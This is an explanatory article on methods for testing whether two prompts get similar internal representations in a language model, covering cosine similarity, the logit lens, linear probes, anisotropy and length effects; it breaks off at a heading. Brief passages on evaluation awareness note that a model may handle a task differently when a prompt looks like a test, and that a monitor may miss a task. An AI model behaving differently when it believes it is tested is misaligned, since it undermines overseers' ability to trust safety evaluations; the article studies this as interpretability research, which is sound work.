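# Testing whether two prompts get similar internal representations in a language model: cosine similarity, the logit lens and linear probes

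## What it means to compare two prompts inside a model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It computes vectors, which are long lists of numbers, for every piece of the text at every stage of processing. Anyone who can run the model can record these vectors for two prompts, such as a question and its paraphrase, and compare them to study whether the model processes the prompts similarly as well as whether it gives similar answers.

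Three common diagnostics take little compute. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two prompts' vectors. The logit lens turns a vector from partway through the model into a next-word prediction, so a researcher can compare the two prompts' predictions stage by stage. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect some property in the vectors of one kind of prompt, then tested on the vectors of the other kind. Depending on the method, "similar" can mean that the vectors point in nearly the same direction, that the predictions are alike, or that the classifier works on both kinds of prompt.

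### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of near-identical layers. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" (an example from *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a transformer first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token. In Google's Gemma4-12B-it, each vector has 3,840 numbers, and 48 layers revise it in turn.

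Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and it does so through a set of attention heads that work in parallel. A feed-forward network, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector that is already there, so the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ is the contribution of attention and $m_\ell$ that of the MLP. The vector at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. The running sequence of hidden states at a position is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and layers pass information to one another by adding to it and reading from it. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes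 it.

In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The state at "Tower" can therefore depend on "Eiffel" but not on "is in", and only the state at the last token can depend on the whole prompt.

After the last layer the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size (the final normalization) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of scores, one per token, and these scores are the logits. A function called softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities that sum to one. With $W$ for the unembedding and $h$ for the final hidden state, the whole step is

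$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h))$$

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the logit for "Paris" is 2 higher than the logit for "London", "Paris" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable, however high or low both logits are. The model predicts the next token at every position in the prompt, but the continuation comes from the prediction at the last position. To write a longer answer, the model appends the chosen token and runs again.

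### A second prompt beside it

A second prompt, "The Colosseum is in", should produce "Rome". Both prompts run through the same weights, so their hidden states at any given layer share the same axes. This isn't true of separately trained models. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no preferred axes, since one could rotate it, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior. The hundredth number in one model's hidden state therefore doesn't correspond to the hundredth number in another's.

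The two prompts may differ in length because "Colosseum" and "Eiffel Tower", for example, may split into different numbers of tokens. The fifth state in one run may then not correspond to the fifth state in the other. Anyone making the comparison has to choose a layer, a position and a pair of prompts, and the result can depend on any of these choices.

The choice of layer matters because the residual stream encodes different things at different depths. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, it encodes little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer, and by the last layer its contents directly determine the next token. Comparing two prompts at an early layer therefore mostly compares their wording, while a very late layer mostly reflects the model's outputs. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo,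 Laio and Baroni (2026) studied the layers in between in the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. They took a set of English sentences and a paraphrase of each, and checked whether sentences that were neighbours in the first set had paraphrases that were neighbours in the second. Agreement was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it fell clearly only at the very last layer, so comparing final hidden states may miss shared meaning. The best layer differs for other contrasts. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 35 models, the layer where a probe best distinguished test prompts from real-use prompts was at a median depth of 46 percent of the way through the model.

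Researchers usually compare representations at the last token because, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes, no other position has access to the entire input. The model also prepares its next token there, which can outweigh everything else in the representation. *Right Makes Might* (2026) reports final-layer cosine similarities between solutions sampled from the small model Qwen3-4B, with ten solutions for each of 1,000 mathematics problems. At the token just before the final answer, pairs of correct solutions were more alike than pairs that included a wrong one. A few tokens later, inside the answer itself, the similarities were all close to 1.0, mainly because the correct solutions were by then writing out the same answer.

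Averaging hidden states over tokens makes it possible to compare prompts of different lengths, but it loses word order. *LinguaMap* (2026) uses such an average to compare prompts with their translations. Acevedo and colleagues tried both averaging and concatenating the hidden states of the last few tokens. Compared with concatenation, averaging raised the similarity of paraphrases, which say the same thing in a different order, and lowered the similarity of sentences that share only their grammatical structure. In informal tests, they found that last-token states gave similar patterns with a weaker signal.

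When the prompts can share a stretch of text, comparing their states there is cleaner than either. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) study programming requests that all end in the same suffix, built so that the suffix always falls at the same token positions. Any difference between the states there must come from the earlier text.

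A matched pair is two prompts that differ only in the respect under study. For example, the paraphrase set of Acevedo and colleagues pairs "We must carefully observe the rules" with "The rules must be followed with care", which has the same meaning but different wording and grammar. The same study also pairs the first sentence with "We can barely see the stars", which has the same grammar but an unrelated meaning. It pairs other sentences at random, and these pairs score zero at every layer, which provides a baseline for the other scores.

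Poorly matched prompts can produce a spurious result. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a probe trained to tell test prompts from real-use prompts had learned the format instead. It labelled 94.5 percent of real-use prompts as tests once the experimenters rewrote them in a benchmark format such as multiple choice. When format and context varied independently in the training prompts, this error fell to 7.2 percent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) is more careful, using 16 pairs that share a task and match in style, length and topic, although 16 pairs is not many for ruling out every other difference.

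Most of the interest lies in a few kinds of pair, each with its own practical worry behind it:

- Paraphrases: wording alone can change how well a model does a task, and developers want to know where inside the model the difference starts.
- Translations: if the model processes a question alike in English and Turkish, what it learned in one language should be available in the other.
- Test and real-use framings: a safety test is poor evidence about deployment if the model handles the same task differently when the prompt looks like a test.
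- Instructions and worked examples: both can specify the same task, but a monitor that recognizes the task from one may miss it in the other.

### Four senses of "similar"

Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the hidden states of prompts A and B at the chosen layer and position. "The model treats A and B the same way" can mean any of four things.

Comparing two prompts can mean checking whether the model gives the *same output* on both. Either the most probable next token is the same or, more strictly, every token has the same probability, $p_A = p_B$. The model may still compute that output differently on each prompt. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that computes 17 + 35 from text and 91 − 39 from an image. The answer is 52 both times, but this doesn't show whether the model uses one internal notion of number for both.

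It can mean *close states*, where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are more alike, by some stated measure, than the states of suitable control prompts. The definition includes controls because a raw score is hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated prompts score. Close states and the same output can each occur without the other. The final normalization discards length, so doubling the length of a final hidden state leaves the prediction unchanged, even though it moves the state far away in space. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift in the final state can change which one ranks higher.

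A third meaning is *same readable information*, which holds when a single readout $g$, chosen from a stated class such as linear functions, returns the correct value of some property from both $h_A$ and $h_B$. If each prompt needs its own readout, both states contain the information but perhaps in different forms. Whether two states count as similar also depends on the class of functions allowed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that representations which look distinct when only rigid transformations are allowed can be identical under more flexible ones.

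Linear probes can recover information that cosine similarity reflects poorly. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026), linear probes on a Llama model's hidden states distinguished 30 personas with an average AUROC of 0.972. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Classifying the same states by their nearest neighbours in cosine similarity did about 0.20 worse. Two prompts can also produce different outputs even when the same information is readable from their hidden states. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B counted repeated tokens under several wordings of the instruction. For two of the wordings, the logit lens decoded "10", the correct count, from the state entering layer 26, but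 the model answered 14 to one and 10 to the other.

The strongest meaning is *shared computation*, in which the same components, such as attention heads and MLPs, compute the same intermediate quantities on both prompts and respond the same way when those quantities change. An intermediate quantity is something the model computes between prompt and answer, such as which landmark the prompt is about. Suppose A is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and B is "The city where you will find the Eiffel Tower is". If the computation is shared, the same heads should identify the landmark in both. Replacing the model's internal representation of the Eiffel Tower with that of the Colosseum, without changing the prompts, should then change both answers to "Rome".

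The condition about change comes from work on causal abstraction, a theory of when a network implements a given algorithm. To test this, researchers swap a quantity in the algorithm and the corresponding part of the network's state, then check whether the two outputs agree. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines the score as the proportion of swaps for which the outputs agree, so a network can implement an algorithm to a greater or lesser degree. Here the same condition applies to two prompts in one network instead of an algorithm and a network.

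Two prompts can also share computation to varying degrees, and how much they share depends on which components one counts. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, identified the 20 attention heads that contribute most to conveying a task when the prompt gives instructions, and the 20 that contribute most when it gives worked examples. In the Llama models they highlight, the two sets had only 4 to 7 heads in common. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked instead for heads whose output, decoded into words, describes the task ("opposite" for a request for antonyms), and found that the two prompt styles shared 73 percent of them. These results are compatible because they are counts of different heads.

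Whether two computations count as the same depends just as much on the level of description. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hand-coded transformers that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Some sort the list and check it, while others use counting to detect duplicates. Nearly everyone would call sorting and counting different computations, but whether sorting upwards differs from sorting downwards depends on how much detail the description includes. Sun and Toneva argue that defining "same algorithm" without choosing a level of detail leads to pathological results. A claim of shared computation should therefore name the components and quantities it covers.

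The three diagnostics line up with these meanings as follows.

| Diagnostic | What it compares | What it measures directly |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of final hidden states | The directions of two vectors | Close states |
| Logit lens disagreement | The next-token answers read from both prompts at one layer | Same readable information, for the next token only and with the model's own unembedding as the readout; at the final layer, same output |
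| Probe transfer | The performance of one trained readout on a kind of prompt it was not trained on | Same readable information, for the property the probe learned |

Cosine similarity, the logit lens and linear probes do not measure whether two prompts share computation. They are applied only to states the model has already produced, and whether computation is shared depends partly on what would happen if those states were different.

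## Cosine similarity between final hidden states

The cosine similarity of two hidden states is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(h_A, h_B) = \frac{h_A \cdot h_B}{\|h_A\|\,\|h_B\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths. Some papers instead report cosine distance, which is one minus cosine similarity.

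To compare two prompts, a researcher runs each through the model, takes the last layer's hidden state at the last token, and computes the cosine similarity between the two states. For a set of matched pairs, researchers usually report the mean similarity and compare it with the mean for control pairs. The mean can hide exceptions, so researchers also benefit from looking at the individual scores. For example, nine pairs at 1.00 and one at 0.50 have the same mean as ten pairs at 0.95.

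"The last-layer state" can refer to the vector before or after the final normalization, and the two can give different cosines. Most current models use RMSNorm, which divides the state by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. The division changes only the state's length, so it doesn't affect the cosine, but the gains can. For example, gains of 3 and 1 turn the states (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.8.

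Software does not always make clear which vector it returns. The Transformers library, which many researchers use to run open models, can return a list of the states after every layer. Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, part of the library's documentation, warns that the last entry in this list does not always match the output named "last hidden state", because some models normalize or otherwise process the state before returning it. A simple check is to multiply the returned vector by the unembedding. If the result matches the model's logits, the vector has already gone through the final normalization. (Some models cap their logits afterwards, in which case the ranking of tokens should still match.)

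### How close is close enough?

A high cosine at the last layer seems to imply that the model is about to give the same answer to both prompts. Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding the Evidence* that two positions with a cosine near 1 "produce nearly identical next-token distributions", since the logits are the product of the final state and the unembedding. They compare positions within a single response, but the argument would apply equally to two prompts.

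It is certainly true when the cosine is exactly 1 and the states have the same length, because they are then the same vector. How close to 1 the cosine needs to be depends on three other quantities.

Suppose both states have length $r$. RMSNorm guarantees this if one counts the gains as part of the unembedding, and $r$ is then the square root of the number of coordinates. Expanding the squared distance between the states gives $r^2 + r^2 - 2r^2\cos$, so

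$$\|h_A - h_B\| = r\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$$

Let $y$ be the model's top token on prompt A and $z$ any rival, with unembedding vectors $w_y$ and $w_z$. The logit margin of $y$ over $z$ is $m = (w_y - w_z)\cdot h_A$. On prompt B the margin differs from this by $(w_y - w_z)\cdot(h_B - h_A)$. A dot product can never exceed the product of the two lengths, so $y$ is sure to stay ahead of $z$ if

$$m > r\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}\;\|w_y - w_z\|$$

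For $y$ to be sure of remaining the top answer, this condition has to hold for every rival. When the cosine is high, the condition is only slightly stricter than necessary. The exact threshold replaces $\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$ with $\sqrt{1-\cos^2}$, and at a cosine of 0.98 these are 0.200 and 0.199. Below the exact threshold, there is always some state with the same length and the same cosine that puts $z$ ahead.

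The condition is hard to meet at realistic sizes. A state with 3,840 coordinates has length 62 after normalization, so two states with a cosine of 0.99 can be 8.8 apart. If the two unembedding vectors differ by a vector of length 1, the margin can change by as much as 8.8, which multiplies the odds between the two tokens by about 6,400. To keep that factor below 2 in the worst case, the cosine would have to be above about 0.99994.

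The worst case requires the states to differ exactly along $w_y - w_z$. If they differed in a random direction, the margin would typically change by only 0.14 and the odds by about 15 percent, which is why states with a high cosine can often give similar predictions. But there is no reason to expect the differences at the last layer to be random, since training shapes the final state so that the unembedding can convert it into an answer. The final states of two prompts with different answers should differ along the directions that separate those answers.

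The inference can fail badly, as in a model with a two-token vocabulary and three-dimensional hidden states. Suppose the unembedding vectors are (0, 2, 0) for "Yes" and (0, −2, 0) for "No", and all hidden states have the same length.

| Pair of states | Cosine | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0) | 0.98 | "Yes" at 98%, "No" at 98% |
| (10, 1, 0) and (−10, 1, 0) | −0.98 | "Yes" at 98% for both |

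In the first pair, the dot product of the states is 100 − 1 = 99 and each has a squared length of 101, so the cosine is 99/101. The first state gives logits of 2 for "Yes" and −2 for "No", a margin of 4, so the softmax probability of "Yes" is 98 percent. The second state gives the reverse logits. The states are 2 apart and the unembedding vectors are 4 apart, so the margin would have to exceed 2 × 4 = 8 for the condition to guarantee the same answer. With a margin of 4, the condition guarantees this only when the cosine is above about 0.995.

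The first coordinate dominates the cosine but has no effect on the answer, because both unembedding vectors are zero there. Real hidden states often share a few dominant directions (anisotropy), so even unrelated prompts can have high cosine similarity.

Xiao and colleagues' experiments do not depend on the strict form of their argument. They train a small "student" model to reason like a larger "teacher", using only selected tokens from the student's responses. They pick out the tokens where the student is most uncertain about how to continue, then score every other token by its highest final-layer cosine similarity to any of these, on the theory that a high score marks a step in the same piece of reasoning. With a 1.5-billion-parameter student and a 14-billion-parameter teacher, training on all tokens gave an average accuracy of 18.33 percent on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding tokens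 chosen by cosine similarity alone gave 19.65 percent, adding tokens chosen by disagreement between student and teacher gave 19.36 percent, and combining the two gave 20.07 percent.

These small gains suggest that cosine is useful for ranking tokens within a response. The method rescales the scores within each response, so the raw cosines don't have to be close to 1. The strict argument, that a cosine near 1 requires the same next-token distribution, fits the method poorly. Under that argument, a word such as "therefore" and an intermediate result in the same derivation could not score that highly, because they usually come before different words.

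### No two prompts produce the same state

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in a standard transformer, any two distinct prompts have different final hidden states at the last token with probability one, even if the model treats the prompts as equivalent.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' states as a function of the model's weights. A transformer's operations are real-analytic, a type of smooth function, so this distance is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For any two prompts, some weights give different states, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same state, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that this remains true after any finite number of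 ordinary gradient-descent steps. Someone could still make the states identical deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same input vector.

The theorem sets no minimum distance, so two distinct states could be extremely close. The researchers compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. The nearest neighbours they inspected came from almost identical texts. One of the closest pairs in Llama-3.1-8B was a code snippet and the same snippet with extra blank lines at the end. Their final states were 1.274 apart.

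They also tested prompts that share a next token by adding "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to the end of 10,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens each. The model predicts "dog" every time. The smallest distances between any two of the resulting states were as follows.

| Layer | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.087 |
| Middle | 0.265 | 0.733 | 2.302 |
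| Last | 3.494 | 6.227 | 18.913 |

The states start out very close because every prompt ends with the same token, and they move apart as attention brings in information from the unrelated passages. The passages still affect the states at the last layer, even though the prediction is the same. A smaller change to the prompt also separates the states. When translation or addition prompts differed only in the symbol between question and answer, such as an arrow or a colon, the smallest last-layer distances ranged from 2.3 to 37.3 across the same three models.

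These are Euclidean distances, and converting them to cosines requires the lengths of the states. If both states had length 64, a distance of 6.227 would correspond to a cosine of 0.995, so the distances are compatible with very high cosines. They are also minimums, so most pairs are further apart. Models scale their states differently, so Phi-4-mini's larger distances are not evidence that it separates prompts more sharply.

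Any two prompts produce final states with a nonzero difference, so such a difference is no evidence that the model handles the prompts differently. Outputs also differ if the comparison is strict enough. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, no two system prompts (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) give a model exactly the same distribution of responses across a set of queries. Similarity is a matter of degree for both hidden states and outputs, so a similarity score needs controls.

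### The same model with different cosines

Even the comparison between a matched pair and a control pair depends on the arbitrary coordinates in which the model stores its states. Cain (2026) points out that one can apply any invertible linear map to a hidden representation and the inverse map to the weights that read it. The network still computes the same function, but the cosines can change.

In the Yes/No model, we can divide the first coordinate of every state by 100 and multiply the first coordinate of every unembedding vector by 100 to compensate. The vectors for "Yes" and "No" are zero in that coordinate, so they stay the same, and so does every prediction. But the cosine is now −0.98 for the pair with opposite answers and 0.98 for the pair with the same answer, so the ranking of the two pairs has reversed.

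Real transformers allow the same kind of change. Doubling one of the gains in the final normalization and halving the matching column of the unembedding leaves every logit the same but changes the cosines between normalized states. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) considers models whose final states and unembedding differences both span the whole space. If all the output probabilities of two such models agree, their final states can differ only by an invertible linear map. Such a map can change the cosines, although a linear probe can compensate for it by adjusting its weights.

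This result is easy to confuse with a better-known one about the cosine between two tokens' unembedding vectors. *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proves that this cosine gives no information about the probabilities a language model assigns to the two tokens. If their unembedding vectors differ, one can construct a model that gives exactly the same probabilities as the original on every input but has a cosine of 1, and another that has a cosine of −1.

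The construction adds one fixed vector $v$ to every unembedding vector. This shifts every logit by the same amount, $h \cdot v$, and leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. In the Yes/No model, the two unembedding vectors have a cosine similarity of −1. Adding (0, 4, 0) to both gives (0, 6, 0) and (0, 2, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 1, but "Yes" still has a probability of 98 percent for the state (10, 1, 0).

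This theorem is about the vectors for possible answers and does not establish whether cosines between hidden states are meaningful. Nielsen (2026) makes the same distinction in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, an earlier working paper with the full proof. The construction does not carry over to hidden states, because adding a fixed vector to every hidden state changes different tokens' logits by different amounts and so generally changes the probabilities. Nor does the construction affect the margin condition, which uses only the difference $w_y - w_z$, and this stays the same when both vectors shift together. Nielsen and Grivas also find that cosines between differences of unembedding vectors determine which rankings of tokens a model can produce.

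A trained model has one particular set of coordinates. Cosines in those coordinates may still track something of interest, but this has to be tested empirically.

### Adding tests to a programming prompt

In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) used cosine distance to measure how much adding tests to a programming prompt changes a model's hidden states. The tests are sample inputs with the outputs a correct program should return. The baseline prompt describes a task in words, a second version adds tests for that task, and a third adds tests copied from a different task. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last prompt token in all 64 layers of Qwen3.6-27B for 175 tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, then averaged the cosine distance from the baseline over tasks and layers.

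| Source of the tests | Distance with relevant tests | Distance with irrelevant tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 0.0185 | 0.0386 |
| Written by another model | 0.0236 | 0.0433 |

Irrelevant tests moved the states about twice as far as relevant ones, and in all four cases the distance was largest at the last layer. But the irrelevant tests also included the other task's interface, such as its function name and input format. The larger distance could therefore come from the mismatch between the two interfaces rather than from the model distinguishing relevant tests from irrelevant ones.

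Liang and colleagues conclude that the size of a shift does not determine its benefit. With the original tests, the model solved 69 tasks from the description alone, 74 with relevant tests and 68 with irrelevant ones, but a gain of five tasks could easily be due to chance. On MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python tasks, the mean distance was 0.0234 with one added test, 0.0262 with two and 0.0289 with three, while the share of correct programs was 65.9 percent with one test and 68.3 percent with two or three. Removing the description and keeping only the tests produced the largest shift in that series, 0.0428, and made the programs worse.

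Another reason for this is that they measured the final state at the end of the prompt, which directly determines only the first token of the program. That token may be the same for a correct and an incorrect solution, and the code that makes the program right or wrong may come hundreds of tokens later.

A separate experiment in the same paper uses much more closely matched prompts, but the hidden-state recordings do not cover it. The two prompts share a description, such as "remove duplicates from a list", and the same sample inputs. Only the expected outputs differ: one prompt's outputs keep the original order, and the other's are sorted. Qwen3.6-27B wrote programs that followed the intended rule for both prompts in 60.6 percent of cases. The cosine similarity between the hidden states for these prompts would be easier to interpret, because the prompts differ only in the intended rule.

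### Damaged prompts and their clean originals

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) tested more directly whether cosine similarity predicts behavior. They damaged part of a prompt without changing the correct answer, then checked whether the model still found it. To see how the model's internal states differ between recoveries and failures, they computed the cosine similarity between its hidden state on the damaged prompt and its hidden state on the clean one.

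The first experiments used small transformers with attention but no MLPs, trained to continue number sequences such as 2, 5, 3, 6, 4, 7. The test sequences had between 10 and 90 percent of their numbers zeroed or replaced. In the ten-layer model, the cosine similarity between the last position's hidden states for the damaged and clean sequences stayed around 0.95 through all layers when the model recovered. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the final layer.

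Heavier damage lowers the cosine and makes failure more likely, so the cosine might predict failure only because it reflects how much of the prompt is missing. Garg and Beck therefore also evaluated it separately at each level of damage. Its AUROC for telling recoveries from failures was still between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the layer and the type of damage. In these small models, cosine similarity to the clean state is a good indicator of whether the computation still works despite the damage.

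The result was weaker in five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Garg and Beck gave them science questions, commonsense questions and questions about a passage, and damaged the prompts by deleting words, replacing words, scrambling spelling or inserting irrelevant sentences. On passage questions with deleted or replaced words, failed cases drifted away from the clean state in late layers. With milder damage, and on the other two tasks, correct and failed cases often had similar cosines.

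Linear probes trained on the damaged prompt's state did better than cosine in these models, so the states contained information about the outcome. Garg and Beck suggest that MLPs and broad pretraining lead a model to encode this information in a form that a single angle doesn't capture. The margin condition suggests a simpler version of this explanation, in which cosine counts differences in every direction according to their size, but the answer depends on a few directions that a trained probe can learn.

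Cosine similarity is also impractical here because computing it requires the clean prompt, and a deployed system that receives a damaged prompt usually has no clean copy. A probe needs only the damaged prompt's hidden state. Garg and Beck's probes used that state after the first layer, before the model had written anything, and predicted failure with an average AUROC between 0.75 and 0.80 in each of the five models. Those figures pool all levels of damage, so the probes may have succeeded partly by detecting how badly the prompt was damaged.

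## What distorts a cosine score, and how to correct it

Real models have components like the dominant first coordinate in the Yes/No example, and some of these raise the cosine score more for certain prompts than for others.

### A few dominant dimensions

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how similar unrelated hidden states are in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. If the states pointed equally in all directions, the average cosine between randomly chosen words would be about 0. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose to almost 1 at the last layer. This crowding of states into a narrow cone, called anisotropy, means that a high cosine doesn't by itself show that two states are unusually similar. For example, if a word's states in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95 but random words average 0.99, the word's states are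 less alike than those of unrelated words, so the 0.95 isn't evidence that context has little effect on them.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the cone to a handful of coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate,

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

so averaging each term over random pairs gives that coordinate's contribution. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates supplied 97 percent of the average cosine. In layer 11 of XLNet, another model of the period, a single coordinate supplied more than 99 percent.

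A coordinate that is large but nearly constant adds about the same amount to every score, so all pairs look similar but their ranking changes little. A coordinate that varies a lot can determine the ranking. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this by deleting the coordinate that contributed most to the scores and recomputing the cosines. In layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained less than 5 percent of the variance in the old ones, so one of the 768 coordinates had mostly determined which tokens counted as similar.

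They also set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, zero when they are equal). In GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT. These "rogue dimensions" responded mainly to full stops and to the first position in the text.

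Anisotropy is also common in current models, though its strength varies. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann measured it in 21 models with up to 14 billion parameters (*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, 2026). Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy measured it in states averaged over whole programs (*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, 2026). *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports values for the last tokens of different prompts.

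| Model | States | Average cosine of unrelated pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Mistral | Last token | About 0.2 | *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* |
| Pythia | Last token | About 0.8 | *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* |
| CodeLlama-7B | Average over a program | 0.74 to 0.97, depending on layer | Diera and colleagues |
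| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Average over a program | 0.84 to 0.95, depending on layer | Diera and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | Random hidden states | 0.99 | Holmström and colleagues |

A cosine of 0.7 between two last-token states would be unusually high in Llama but not in Pythia, so researchers need to measure the typical cosine for their own model, layer and position. A high typical cosine makes scores harder to interpret, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model performs worse. Holmström and colleagues trained each model on tasks in English and tested it in other languages, and the two families that did best, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also among the most anisotropic.

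How close together the states are also depends on the text. In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, Li, Livescu and colleagues (2025) sorted 100,000 passages by how well a model predicted them. In the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, the final-layer states of poorly predicted passages were closer together than those of well-predicted ones. Two garbled prompts could therefore score higher than two fluent ones just because the model predicts them poorly.

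### Very large activations at the first token

Averaging over tokens can raise scores even further, because in many transformers the first token's hidden state has a far larger norm than the others. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared words in small open models and found that averages including the first token had a cosine of about 1.000 for essentially any two words, including random pairs.

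Suppose the first token's state has length 1,000 and is the same in both prompts. Each prompt has nine other tokens with states of length 10, and all 18 of these states are perpendicular to the first state and to one another. The sums of the two prompts' states have a dot product of 1,000,000 and squared lengths of 1,000,900, so their cosine is 0.999, even though the prompts share only the first token's state. Averaging the states instead of summing them leaves the cosine unchanged.

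Cárdenas Piepereit links the effect to "attention sinks", early tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever their content. Timkey and van Schijndel had already seen signs of it in GPT-2, where the states of pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine above 0.99 in layers 2 to 11, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

The remedy is to leave the first position out of the average. This loses nothing if the first token is a standard start marker. But some tokenizers add no marker, so the average omits the prompt's own first token, which matters when the prompt is only a word or two long.

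### Prompt length

Averaging over tokens also tends to give longer prompts higher scores. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive this by treating each token's state as a shared vector $\mu$ plus random noise. Averaging preserves $\mu$, but the noise partly cancels, and its typical length shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a prompt of $n$ tokens. The averages of long prompts therefore lie close to $\mu$, and so to each other, whatever the prompts are about. For prompts of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected cosine is roughly

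$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\rho/m)(1+\rho/n)}}$$

where $\rho$ is the squared length of the noise in one token's state divided by the squared length of $\mu$. Mitra and Kumar ran a simulation on random vectors with $\rho$ at about 41. At that value, the formula gives a cosine of 0.20 for two 10-token prompts, 0.71 for two 100-token prompts and 0.96 for two 1,000-token prompts, although none of them has any content.

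They then measured 428 English sentences and their German translations in Mistral-7B. The ratio of the shorter token count to the longer one explained 33 percent of the variance in cosine. For French, it explained 23 percent. In four code models, length alone explained between 52 and 75 percent of the variance in "Python proximity", which is how much closer a program is to its Python version than to its versions in other languages.

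The formula doesn't fully account for these results. It depends on both lengths, not just their ratio. It also predicts little effect when $\mu$ is close to zero or so large that every cosine is already near 1. A loose translation may also differ from the original in meaning as well as length, so part of the 33 percent could come from the difference in meaning.

A cross-language comparison of averaged states still needs some control for length. *LinguaMap* has none, and it describes its averages as robust even when tokenization differs substantially between languages, which is when length is most likely to matter. Using the last token's state instead of an average may not remove the effect of length. In CLIP, a model that matches captions to images, Mitra and Kumar found that length explained 21 percent of the variance in cosine for the end-token state and under 1 percent for the average.

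Diera and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-Coder, the similarity between a programming language and English task descriptions had a rank correlation of up to 0.96 with the average length of programs in that language. They therefore kept only programs of 200 to 800 characters, which cut the spread in average length between languages from sixfold to 1.6-fold. But this favors unusually long programs in terse languages and unusually short ones in wordy languages. After matching length and subtracting the mean state, they found no single programming language at the center, whereas earlier geometric studies had found Go, or C and its relatives, there.

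### Centered kernel alignment

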